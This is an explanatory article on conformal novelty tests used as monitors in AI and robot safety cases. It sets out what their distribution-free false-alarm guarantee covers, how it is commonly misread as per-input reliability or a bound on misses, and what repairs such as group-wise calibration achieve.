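# Misreadings of distribution-free novelty guarantees in AI safety assurance

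## What a conformal novelty test guarantees

A conformal novelty test is a statistical procedure for detecting when an input to a machine learning system does not resemble the system's ordinary inputs. It converts the score from any program that rates inputs for strangeness into an alarm, with a mathematical cap on how often ordinary inputs will set the alarm off. The test belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book. Statisticians call the cap distribution-free because it holds whatever distribution the data have, provided that the new input and the ordinary ones were generated in the same way.

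Engineers have built such tests into monitors for robots and self-driving vehicles, and a proven cap on the error rate is attractive in an argument that an AI system is safe. The cap is real, but it applies only to one kind of error on certain inputs. How the test works determines which error and which inputs.

### From a score to an alarm

A conformal novelty test starts with an anomaly score, a number that a detector gives each input. Here a higher score means a more unusual input. A score of 0.73 means very little on its own, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which inputs are flagged. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026), people usually choose it by intuition or by looking at a plot, and then cannot tell how often it will flag normal inputs by mistake.

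The conformal test replaces the threshold with a ranking. The developer sets aside a batch of ordinary inputs that were not used to train the detector, called the calibration set, and records their scores. Any input from the same distribution as the calibration set is an inlier. An inlier can still be harmful, because a system's ordinary traffic may include harmful requests.

When a new input arrives, the test counts how many calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. With $n$ calibration scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and a new score $S_{\text{new}}$, the conformal p-value is

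$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that few ordinary inputs looked as strange as the input being tested. The developer chooses a tolerated false-alarm rate α in advance, and the test raises an alarm whenever p is at most α.

With a calibration set of 999 inputs and α = 1%, the monitor sounds the alarm when no more than nine calibration scores equal or exceed the new score. Nine such scores give p = (1 + 9)/1000 = 1%, which still triggers the alarm, but a tenth raises p to 1.1%, above the threshold.

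The calibration inputs must be data that were not used to train the detector. A detector tends to give its own training data low novelty scores, so a new inlier would score high by comparison and be flagged too often. If the calibration inputs are held out until training is finished, the same fixed function scores both them and the new inputs, so the scores are comparable.

### Why the cap holds

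The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though each draw affects the next. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an example that fits neither description, in which two binary variables come out as (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and as (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Knowing one variable helps to guess the other, but the two are exchangeable because swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

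Now suppose that the new input is an inlier, and put its score into a bag with the 999 calibration scores. Under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to be any of the thousand. Its rank R, counting from the highest score down, is therefore equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1000. The p-value is just R divided by n + 1, and so

$$P(p \le \alpha) = P\big(R \le \alpha(n+1)\big) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

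where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the argument in essentially these lines. For 999 calibration inputs and α = 1% the middle term is 10/1000, so the cap is exact: an inlier raises an alarm with probability 1%, neither more nor less.

The exact false-alarm rate assumes that no two scores are equal. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they make alarms less frequent. If a crude detector gives its top score to thirty of the 999 calibration inputs, no new input can get a p-value below 3.1%, and the alarm will never sound. The cap on the false-alarm rate still holds, but only because there are no alarms.

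The proof fails without the "+1" in the formula. Suppose there are only 50 calibration inputs and α is still 1%. If the developer drops the correction and divides the count by 50, the test raises an alarm whenever a new score beats all 50. An inlier does that one time in 51, which is almost double the guaranteed rate. With the correction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so the test can never raise an alarm. The corrected test needs at least 99 calibration inputs before it can raise one at the 1% level. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that for decades statisticians commonly left the "+1" out of permutation tests, the older family of tests from which this one descends, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that the omission could badly inflate error rates in small samples.

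### The guarantee in one sentence

What the proof establishes is this. *For any anomaly score that the developer fixed beforehand, if the calibration inputs and a new inlier are exchangeable, then the probability that this inlier raises an alarm, taken over the random draw of both the calibration set and the inlier, is at most α.*

The inputs in that sentence are inliers. The proof applies only if the new input came from the same source as the calibration set. Statisticians call any other source an alternative. Examples are a type of image that the training data lacked and a new style of attack on a chatbot.

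α limits the false alarm rate, which is the probability that an inlier raises an alarm, but not the miss rate, which is the probability that an input from a stated alternative raises no alarm. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is one minus the miss rate. The misses that matter most for safety are those on dangerous novelties, which are inputs that are not inliers and on which the AI system would cause serious harm.

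The probability is an average over both the calibration set and the new input. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, call such p-values marginally valid, and a bound of this kind is a marginal guarantee. They explain that this means the system works on average across researchers with different data sets, so a developer with an unlucky calibration set could still have a false alarm rate above 1%.

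The guarantee depends on the assumption that the old inputs and the new one are exchangeable. This assumption can fail once the system is in use and its inputs begin to drift.

A p-value of 0.5% means that an ordinary input would look this strange about one time in 200. It is easy to misread this as a 0.5% chance that the input is ordinary. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common real anomalies are. Statisticians use a separate quantity for this, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised in a batch.

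The two rates can differ widely. Suppose the monitor in the running example screens 100,000 inputs in a day, of which 99,900 are inliers and 100 come from an alternative distribution that it detects 90% of the time. It will raise about 999 false alarms and 90 true ones. The false alarm rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but about 92% of the alarms are false.

A procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 controls the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the $m$ p-values of a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Conformal p-values in a batch are correlated because every input is ranked against the same calibration set, and this correlation invalidates some other methods. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's combination test, which pools a batch of p-values to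 test whether it contains any outlier at all, can have a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the nominal 5% when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below its target despite the correlation, again on average over calibration sets.

In a demonstration on a public data set of space shuttle readings, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 20%, Hennhöfer and colleagues measured a false discovery rate of 18% and a detection rate of 99%. A theorem bounds the false discovery rate but not the detection rate, which depends on how well that detector separates those anomalies from normal readings. On the day of 100,000 inputs, the procedure would most likely flag nothing. With 999 calibration scores, no p-value can fall below 0.1%, and at a target of 10% the procedure would need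 1,000 inputs at that value before it flagged any. Only about 100 inliers would be expected to have that p-value, along with at most 100 other inputs.

### Why safety engineers want it

The conformal test is appealing partly because the developer has to know so little. The textbook alternative is to assume that the scores of ordinary inputs follow a bell curve and set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which would flag 1% of them. If the scores actually follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, the same threshold flags about 3.6% of ordinary inputs, and the developer may not find out until the system is running. The conformal test doesn't require an assumption about the distribution's shape, a good detector, or a large sample. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the guarantee is "finite-sample", meaning that it holds at any value of n, whereas much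 of classical statistics offers only an approximation that improves as the data grow. The model can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof uses only the ranks of its scores.

False alarms also create work, because each one requires someone to investigate or a machine to stop. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that frequent false alarms wear down the people who answer them until they stop trusting the system. With a cap of 1%, an operator can plan for about a thousand needless checks a day, on average, from 100,000 ordinary inputs, and can either hire enough people to handle them or choose a smaller α.

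These properties attracted the makers of self-driving systems. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), from Vanderbilt University, addresses the risk that unfamiliar data can cause a neural network to make large errors and so compromise safety. It sets out the need for a detector that is fast enough to run live and limits false alarms, and it uses conformal methods to get what it calls "a well-calibrated false alarm rate". Recent work on robots also uses conformal methods. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses them because they need few samples and no assumption about how the robot's runs are distributed. Its monitor watches a whole run, and the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run is at most the chosen level, so long as new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration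 runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a monitor for robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. It also calibrates on successful runs only, and its alarm threshold changes during the run. Because the inliers in both works are successful runs, the theorem limits how often the monitor interrupts a robot that was going to succeed, but how often it catches a robot that is about to fail has to be measured by experiment.

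A figure of this kind fits naturally into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes a growing body of work on applying them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains one common way to build them, in which an argument links each claim about the system to evidence that has been measured or proved. A theorem that holds for any model and any data distribution is about as strong as evidence gets, but the argument linking it to a claim is the weak point. The theorem supports the claim that an inlier raises an alarm at most 1% of the time, but not the claim that the monitor will catch unfamiliar inputs.

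### Early doubts in AI safety

AI safety researchers considered conformal methods early and were not convinced by them. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys eight open problems. One is inductive ambiguity identification, which means getting a system to detect when its training data do not determine how it should treat a new case, and to ask a human. The paper illustrates this with an old parable in which an army neural network was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, and the network learned to recognise the weather instead. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days.

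Conformal prediction seemed useful here. In its usual form, it gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of just one. It runs the ranking test once for each candidate label and keeps the labels that pass. The set contains the true label at a chosen rate, say 95%. To maintain that rate, the method must usually give an ambiguous input several labels, and a set with several labels can serve as a signal to ask for help.

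Taylor and colleagues named two shortcomings. First, the exchangeability assumption is only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they thought such assumptions far too strong for a capable system operating in the world. In their example, the Soviets disguise their tanks once they learn that the classifier is in use, so deploying the system changes its inputs. Second, a 95% rate is no use where a single error could be very harmful. They had in mind guarantees that after some period the system makes no significant mistakes at all.

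They contrasted it with KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, in which a system keeps a list of hypotheses that still fit the data and answers only when all of them agree. Under certain conditions, such a learner makes no critical errors and asks for help only a limited number of times. This guarantee is stronger, but it also requires a stronger assumption, that one of the hypotheses is correct. Efficient algorithms exist only for simple classes of hypotheses.

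The complaint about the 95% rate needs some care when applied to a novelty test. A label set that omits the true label could do harm, so a 5% rate of such errors may well be intolerable, whereas a false alarm mostly takes up someone's time, and a 1% rate is often fine. Taylor and colleagues wanted the rate of harmful mistakes to be near zero, and the nearest equivalent for a novelty monitor is the miss rate on dangerous novelties. Lowering α from 1% to 0.01% does not reduce that miss rate, because it makes the alarm harder to trigger for every input, including dangerous ones.

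A few months later, in slides for a January 2017 workshop on beneficial AI, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues at Oregon State University tested how conformal prediction behaves when an input belongs to a class missing from the training data (*Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, 2017). The guarantee is that the prediction set will probably contain the true label, so it does not cover this case, where the true label is not among the candidates. Ideally, the method would reject every known label and return an empty set, which could trigger an alarm.

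The workshop slides use an ambiguity score to measure how close the method came to returning an empty set for unknown classes. The score is the number of labels in the set minus one, divided by the number of known classes minus one. A set with a single label scores 0. With four known classes, an empty set scores −1/3 and a set with all four labels scores 1. Some experiments held classes out of standard data sets, including one of handwritten digits. Another trained an image network on cats, dogs, a fictional animal and string beans, then showed it mushrooms. On the digits, the score was "less than zero, but far from perfect" because the method sometimes returned the empty set but often did not. The slides conclude that standard conformal prediction does not reliably detect unknown unknowns. They cover only a handful of data sets and report no error rates in the text, so they give little indication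 of how large the failure is in general, but they do show that it happens on easy data.

The group had set out to find guarantees on detection itself, and three of its members later co-wrote a paper that gave one, *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018). The paper observed that no existing algorithm could guarantee a detection rate under general assumptions, and that experimenters seldom even reported detection rates. Its own guarantee required further assumptions, including an upper bound on the share of novel inputs in a sample of unlabelled data.

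The theorem holds as stated, and the errors come from how people read it. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) cautions that clinicians and regulators can misinterpret even a valid guarantee when nobody has explained what it means in practice. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) identifies a common error, which is to describe an average rate as though it applied to the particular case at hand. In safety arguments, this means reading the 1% as the chance of error on the monitor's current input. A more dangerous misreading treats the limit on false alarms as a limit on missed dangers. A third assumes that a rate that held at calibration will still hold after deployment.

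## Average error rates and reliability on a single input

A monitor's false alarm rate of 1% is an average, and the guarantee does not give the monitor's reliability on a single input. Describing the monitor as "99% reliable" makes it easy to conclude, wrongly, that it is "99% reliable on this input". Once the developer has fixed the anomaly score and the calibration set, the monitor is deterministic. In the running example, it raises an alarm whenever a new score is higher than the tenth-highest of the 999 calibration scores. If an operator submitted the same ordinary input a thousand times, the monitor would raise a thousand alarms or none, so the chance of a false alarm on that input is either 0 or 1.

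The 1% error rate is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new inlier. A monitor in service, however, may keep one calibration set for months, and its error rate may differ widely between users, places and weather conditions. The error rate also doesn't give the probability that an input which passes is harmless, because that probability also depends on how common dangerous inputs are.

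### The luck of the calibration set

A monitor needs at least 99 calibration inputs to raise an alarm at the 1% level. With exactly 99, it flags a new input only if that input scores higher than all of them. For as long as the monitor keeps this calibration set, its realised false alarm rate is the share of the inlier population that scores above the highest calibration score. That share exceeds 2% exactly when none of the 99 calibration inputs came from the top-scoring 2% of the population, which has a probability of 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%. So about one in seven developers who follow the procedure correctly end up with more than twice the intended rate. More than half end up below 0.7%, which keeps the average at 1%.

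The general rule, which Bates and colleagues take from earlier work by Vovk, is that when scores have no ties the realised rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$\text{realised rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

In the running example, the realised rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. It lies between roughly 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. It exceeds 1.5% for about 7% of them, which happens when nine or fewer of the 999 calibration inputs come from the top-scoring 1.5% of the population, rather than the expected fifteen.

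| Calibration inputs | Distribution of the realised rate at α = 1% | Chance that it exceeds 1.5% | Chance that it exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Beta(1, 99) | 22% | 13.5% |
| 999 | Beta(10, 990) | about 7% | about 0.5% |
| 1,600 | Beta(16, 1585) | about 3% | below 0.1% |
| 9,999 | Beta(100, 9900) | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Bates and colleagues remark that a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible even with 1,600 calibration points. At a tolerated rate of 10%, by contrast, they consider a rate above 12% very unlikely with the same number of points. The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of calibration inputs above the threshold. A developer who lowers α from 1% to 0.1% therefore needs ten times as much calibration data to keep the same relative precision.

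An unlucky calibration set affects the whole deployment, because the monitor compares every input with the same calibration scores. At 1.7%, an operator with 100,000 ordinary inputs a day has 1,700 needless checks every day instead of 1,000, until somebody recalibrates. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* makes this its main criticism of clinical use. Hospitals calibrate once, or rarely, whereas the standard guarantee describes what happens on average if they calibrate afresh each time. In an experiment on microscope images of colon tissue, with prediction sets that should contain the right tissue type 90% of the time, 19% of calibration sets of size ten gave a rate below 85%. The Beta formula predicts 0.85¹⁰, which is 19.7%. The shortfall had disappeared by the time the calibration sets reached 200 images.

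More calibration data therefore reduces this problem, and a developer can calculate the problem's size beforehand. But more data does not change the fact that the error rate is an average over inputs.

### Groups that take all the false alarms

Suppose that 1% of the ordinary messages to a chatbot are in Welsh and the rest are in English, and that the anomaly detector, trained mostly on English, gives every Welsh message a higher score than any English one. A threshold between the two sets of scores flags every Welsh message and no English one, so the false alarm rate is exactly 1%. Of 100,000 ordinary messages a day, the monitor stops 1,000, all from people writing in Welsh.

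The threshold depends on how many Welsh messages are in the calibration set. Averaged over calibration sets of 999, the test flags about 87% of ordinary Welsh messages and about 0.13% of English ones, which makes a Welsh message nearly 700 times as likely to be flagged. This happens even though the Welsh messages are all inliers, the exchangeability assumption holds, and the theorem is correct.

The cap still limits the false alarm rate within a group, but the limit loosens as the group shrinks. A group that makes up a share δ of ordinary traffic can have a false alarm rate of at most α/δ, since a higher rate would by itself push the overall rate above α. With α = 1%, the limit is 2% for a group that makes up half the traffic, 10% for one that makes up a tenth, and 100% for one that makes up 1%.

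Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the same problem with a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if she is right for more than 95% of the older ones. They note that a patient who gets an inaccurate prediction is not comforted to know that someone else's very accurate one balances it out.

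Concentrated false alarms cause problems that scattered ones do not, even though a false alarm does less harm than a wrong medical prediction. Reviewers who see a thousand harmless Welsh messages a day will learn to approve Welsh messages with little scrutiny, including the rare one that deserves a closer look. The Welsh messages also use up the monitor's whole allowance of alarms, so it flags a strange English message only if that message scores higher than ordinary Welsh.

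Most of the evidence on how often real systems behave like this concerns prediction sets and intervals. There the error is an omitted true answer rather than a false alarm, but averages work the same way. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audits forecasts of the course of Alzheimer's disease. For each patient attribute, it picks out in advance the subgroup at highest risk and compares that subgroup's coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, with the target. Coverage fell short in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and error level. Overall coverage stayed at the target throughout, so a general change in the data is unlikely to explain the shortfalls. Common demographic groups did well. The shortfalls were mainly in groups defined by clinical risk, where patients are rarer or their outcomes more extreme, and where doctors most need the forecast.

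In a larger audit, *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested three families of vision-language models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the candidate classes. They calibrated prediction sets with a 90% target on half of a standard collection of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They then ran the models on other collections, including one of sketches of the same classes, with about 50 per class.

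On the sketches, overall coverage was modestly below 90%, at about 86% for all three families, but it was below 70% in 10–12% of classes and zero in the worst ones. With only 50 images per class, some classes would fall short of 90% by chance, so Sharma and Dutta simulated a predictor with true coverage of 90% in every class. Almost none of its classes fell below 70%.

Coverage tended to fail in the classes where the model's accuracy on sketches was poor (the rank correlation was about 0.7). None of Sharma and Dutta's measurements on the photographs were much help in identifying those classes in advance. Coverage, accuracy and confidence on the photographs each had a correlation below 0.2 with coverage on the sketches. Even when the overall target was raised to 99.9%, and CLIP's sets contained 453 of the 1,000 labels on average, coverage in the worst class was only 31%. Larger models did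 not help much either. The most accurate model they tested classified 73% of the sketches correctly, but its coverage was still below 70% in 11% of classes.

The sketch results mix two causes, because moving from photographs to sketches breaks exchangeability as well as exposing weak classes. In the audit's test on held-out photographs from the original collection, where exchangeability held, coverage in the worst class was only about 20%. Each class had about 25 test images, so the minimum over 1,000 classes is noisy, but chance alone would not reduce a class with 90% coverage to 20%, so the weak classes existed before the shift. As Sharma and Dutta point out, the audit measures coverage and not harm. It also does not estimate how unevenly a novelty monitor's false alarms would be distributed.

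### Why exact validity at every input is out of reach

A separate guarantee for each input would remedy this, but no useful distribution-free version exists when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact value ever recurs. For prediction intervals, the guarantee would be that the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α for a patient with exactly these characteristics, whatever the distribution of the data. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showing that any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

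The data contain no other patient with exactly these characteristics. Outcomes for such patients could differ completely from those of similar patients, and a finite sample would almost certainly not show this. A method that has to work for every distribution must therefore allow for every possible outcome.

The idea also applies to novelty tests, with a worse result. Suppose a test flagged each possible inlier with probability at most 1% over the draw of the calibration set, whatever the distribution of ordinary inputs. Let x be any input that never occurs in ordinary traffic, and consider a second world with the same traffic except that x appears once in a billion inputs. In the second world x is an inlier, so the test may flag it at most 1% of the time. But a calibration set of 999 inputs from that world has only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing x. The two worlds therefore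 produce practically the same calibration sets, so the test must flag x at practically the same rate in both, which is at most about 1%. Since x could be any novel input, the test detects no kind of novelty more often than an alarm that ignores its input and goes off at random about 1% of the time.

The argument requires each individual input to be rare. When inputs take only a few distinct values, each value recurs in the calibration set, and a developer can calibrate for it separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore treat the discrete and continuous settings separately in their chapter on conditional coverage. Assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the input also helps, because nearby cases then provide information about the input in question. Some statistical methods use this to approach validity at each input as the data grow, but they are no longer distribution-free and don't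 guarantee that validity for a finite sample.

A compromise is to require validity within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, rather than for each single input. A crude way to achieve this is to run the ordinary procedure at error level αδ, which by the α/δ bound keeps the error in each such group to at most α. For a novelty monitor with α = 1% and groups as small as 1% of traffic, this method sets the overall false alarm rate at 0.01%. The monitor would then need at least 9,999 calibration inputs before it could raise any alarm, and with that minimum number it would flag only inputs stranger than all of them.

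For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method improves on the crude one if the guarantee must cover every conceivable group of that size. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the patient gets intervals about as wide as 99.5% intervals. The difficulty is the number of groups, which include ones that nobody would ever define, such as those made up of exactly the cases where the method fails.

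Restricting the groups can avoid this problem, for example by using only balls, each containing all patients within some distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. For balls in d dimensions, it is d + 1. If the VC dimension is small compared with δ times the sample size, their method gives intervals nearly as short as if the distribution were known. If it reaches about twice the sample size, only the crude method is left. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so with 1,000 examples, even the collection of balls around images, with distance measured pixel by pixel, is too rich. Any useful group guarantee therefore requires someone to judge which groups matter.

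### Misreadings in medicine and a dispute about averages

People who apply conformal methods often describe them as if they provided the impossible guarantee. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, collected four misconceptions from papers on medical uses. One is that conformal prediction provides individualised uncertainty. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that proposes conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty", on the grounds that standard AI pipelines optimise accuracy over a population although each patient is unique. The confusion may start because the method does use the patient's data to build the prediction set, but the 95% attached to that set is an average over patients.

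In ordinary conformal prediction, the score measures only how badly a candidate label fits the model's output. Some papers wrongly describe it as an absolute measure of how strange a new case is, as though it would protect against changes in the data. That description is more tempting for a novelty test, which does use a score meant to capture strangeness, but whether the score captures it depends on the detector and not on the theorem. Newer methods for handling shift still require the user to choose which shifts to cover, so it is also a misconception that they provide robustness without further assumptions.

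Sceptics make the last error on Hullman's list. They write as if every conformal method had only the average guarantee, overlooking the versions whose guarantee holds within a class or group. Her warning also applies to criticism of novelty monitors, because a developer may have used a version with a group guarantee, which the plain test lacks.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, went further and questioned whether average guarantees are worth having. Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarises his argument and answers it. Recht argued that decisions need guarantees for the case at hand, which are unattainable without assumptions. He added that acting on predictions changes the data and so breaks exchangeability. He also objected that the guarantees involve "conflating the probability the algorithm is correct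 with the probability the prediction is correct". Finally, he argued that if a decision-maker can notice and correct a bad outcome, it hardly matters whether the prediction bands were right, and a single best prediction followed by correction is nearly as good.

Hullman accepted the limitations but disagreed with the conclusion. She replied that no statement of uncertainty captures everything, so each should be compared with what people would otherwise have. A hurried doctor shown a set of possible skin conditions may consider one that she would have overlooked if shown only the model's top guess. A set that varies in size with the model's uncertainty and comes with some guarantee also seems better than a fixed list of the top five. She also thought that Recht had overlooked methods that calibrate separately for each class. In the comments, another researcher reported a pre-registered randomised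 trial in which people labelled more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage. This result supports Hullman's view that the sets are useful, but it is not evidence that the stated rate applies to each case.

Whether a novelty monitor's average false alarm rate is useful depends on the decision. An operator staffing a review desk needs to estimate the total number of false alarms, and the average is the right quantity for that because it doesn't matter which inputs cause them. Reviewers can also release inputs that the monitor stopped by mistake. But the operator can't use the 1% average rate to decide whether to trust the monitor's verdict on one particular input. If the monitor stays silent on a dangerous input, no alarm prompts anyone to correct the mistake.

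### Repairs and what they still average over

A developer can remove the dependence on a lucky calibration set with a moderate loss of sensitivity. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for the developer's own calibration set, at every threshold at once, with a confidence the developer chooses. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of about 2.5% to 3.8%, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%. At the 1% level, the monitor can then raise an alarm only if at most three calibration scores equal or exceed the new one, instead of at most nine.

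A developer who will only ever use the 1% threshold can make a smaller allowance by calculating it from the Beta distribution. If the monitor with 999 calibration inputs raises an alarm only when at most five calibration scores equal or exceed the new one, its realised false-alarm rate follows Beta(6, 994) and stays below 1% with about 93% confidence. Either allowance makes the alarm harder to trigger, for novelties as well as for inliers. The stronger guarantee also remains an average over inputs, so the Welsh speakers could still receive nearly all of the false alarms.

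Group-wise calibration, known in the literature as Mondrian conformal prediction, limits the false alarm rate within each group that the developer can name. If the monitor compares each Welsh or English message only with calibration messages in the same language, the false alarm rate is at most 1% within each language. That rate is an average over the group, so most of the Welsh false alarms could still fall on one dialect. The monitor needs at least 99 calibration inputs from a group before it can raise any alarm in that group at the 1% level. The developer has to gather about 9,900 messages at random to collect 99 in Welsh. Where groups overlap, Barber and colleagues' method uses the most cautious threshold among the groups that contain the input.

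In the audit by Sharma and Dutta, calibrating each class separately raised coverage in the worst class from about 20% to between 52% and 55% on held-out photographs. This is still far from 90%, because a minimum over 1,000 classes with about 25 calibration images each is bound to be low. On the sketches, the per-class thresholds from the photographs gave no benefit in the worst class. A method that uses unlabelled sketches to realign the scores brought CLIP's overall coverage back to 90% but left its worst class at zero. Only calibration on labelled sketches from every class helped substantially. It raised CLIP's worst class to 75%, while the prediction sets grew from about 27 labels to 39. With 15 labelled sketches per class (15,000 in all), the worst class reached about 53%.

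A more flexible approach replaces the list of groups with a class of weighting functions. Let A(X) be 1 if the inlier X raises an alarm and 0 if it does not. The developer chooses a class of functions w in advance and asks that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(X)\,\big(A(X)-\alpha\big)\,\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in the class.}$$

If the only function in the class is the constant 1, this is the ordinary average rate. A function that equals 1 on Welsh messages and 0 elsewhere fixes the rate among Welsh messages, and one that increases gradually with message length rules out a false alarm rate that rises steadily with length. Hullman says this kind of work by Gibbs and colleagues makes the fewest assumptions she knows of, but stresses that the user still has to choose the class. Their guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so the error rate with any particular set can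 still be higher or lower.

Novelty tests further limit how rich the class of weighting functions can be. In a prediction problem, the outcome stays uncertain even when the input is fully known, but an anomaly score depends only on the input. If the weighting functions are flexible enough to reproduce the score, the threshold rises wherever the score rises, and the alarms no longer carry information. This is a practical form of the impossibility argument. Each step towards equal error rates across kinds of input also makes the monitor treat one more kind of unusual input as normal.

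A developer can also compare each input with its neighbours instead of using fixed groups. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that does this. It applies when each input has a context and a measurement, and a novelty is an unusual combination of the two. In the paper's bike-sharing example, rentals peak at about 8:00 and 18:00, so a count that is normal at 8:00 would be unusual at an off-peak hour. The test estimates how extreme each score is among cases with similar contexts, giving more weight to the closest ones, and then uses these estimates as new scores in the usual ranking. Because close neighbours are few, the estimate also uses the unlabelled batch being tested, with a correction for any novelties in it.

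The resulting p-value takes context into account, which can help the test find novelties that an overall ranking would miss. But the theorem still guarantees only that, for an exchangeable inlier, the probability that p ≤ t is at most t, averaged over calibration sets and inputs. It gives no guarantee for rentals at 3:00 in particular. To control the false discovery rate, Wu and colleagues also assume that contexts have the same distribution in the calibration data and the test batch, although they report that the method tolerates some departures from this.

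*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise aims for reliability on particular kinds of input but proves only a marginal guarantee. The method trains a second model on recent labelled data to recognise inputs on which the original classifier is likely to fail, and adjusts the prediction sets accordingly. The sets' reliability for a particular kind of input depends on how well the second model identifies those failures, and the developer has to test it on labelled examples of each kind.

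## Why a cap on false alarms does not limit misses

Suppose a developer has dealt with the problems of averaging, and the monitor's false alarm rate is at most 1% in every group that matters. A safety argument might then continue like this:

1. An inlier raises an alarm with probability at most 1%.
2. So the monitor makes an error on at most 1% of inputs.
3. Missing a novelty is an error.
4. So the monitor misses at most 1% of novelties.

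The first line is the theorem, and the third is true by definition. The second does not follow from the first, which covers only errors on inliers. The proof assumes the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, which need not hold for an input from another source.

The fourth line would not follow even if the second were true. In the earlier example, 100 of the day's 100,000 inputs came from an alternative. A monitor that never raised an alarm would miss all 100 and still be right about 99.9% of the inputs. The false alarm rate is a fraction of the inliers and the miss rate is a fraction of the novelties, so a monitor can make few errors overall and still miss every novelty.

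An input with a p-value of 40% raises no alarm, and an operator may also mistake the high number for a sign that the input is ordinary. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) warn in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a large p-value is not evidence that an input is an inlier, even though a p-value close to 0 is evidence that it is not. A large p-value means only that many ordinary inputs scored at least as high, and a novel input can have a middling score too.

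### Monitors that meet the guarantee and detect nothing

A monitor can satisfy the theorem and still be useless. If the anomaly score is a random number unrelated to the input, the monitor in the running example flags 1% of all inputs, ordinary or novel. This is a valid conformal test, but it misses 99% of novel inputs, whatever distribution they come from.

A monitor that never raises an alarm misses every novel input, yet it meets any cap on false alarms. Its false alarm rate is zero, and so is its false discovery rate, because by convention the share of alarms that are false counts as zero when there are no alarms.

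A developer can build this second monitor by accident. A test at α = 1% with 50 calibration inputs never raises an alarm, because its p-values cannot fall below 1/51 (about 1.96%). After a year of service, the monitor's log would show no false alarms, which looks like excellent performance. If α were raised to 2%, an input that scored higher than all 50 calibration inputs would trigger an alarm.

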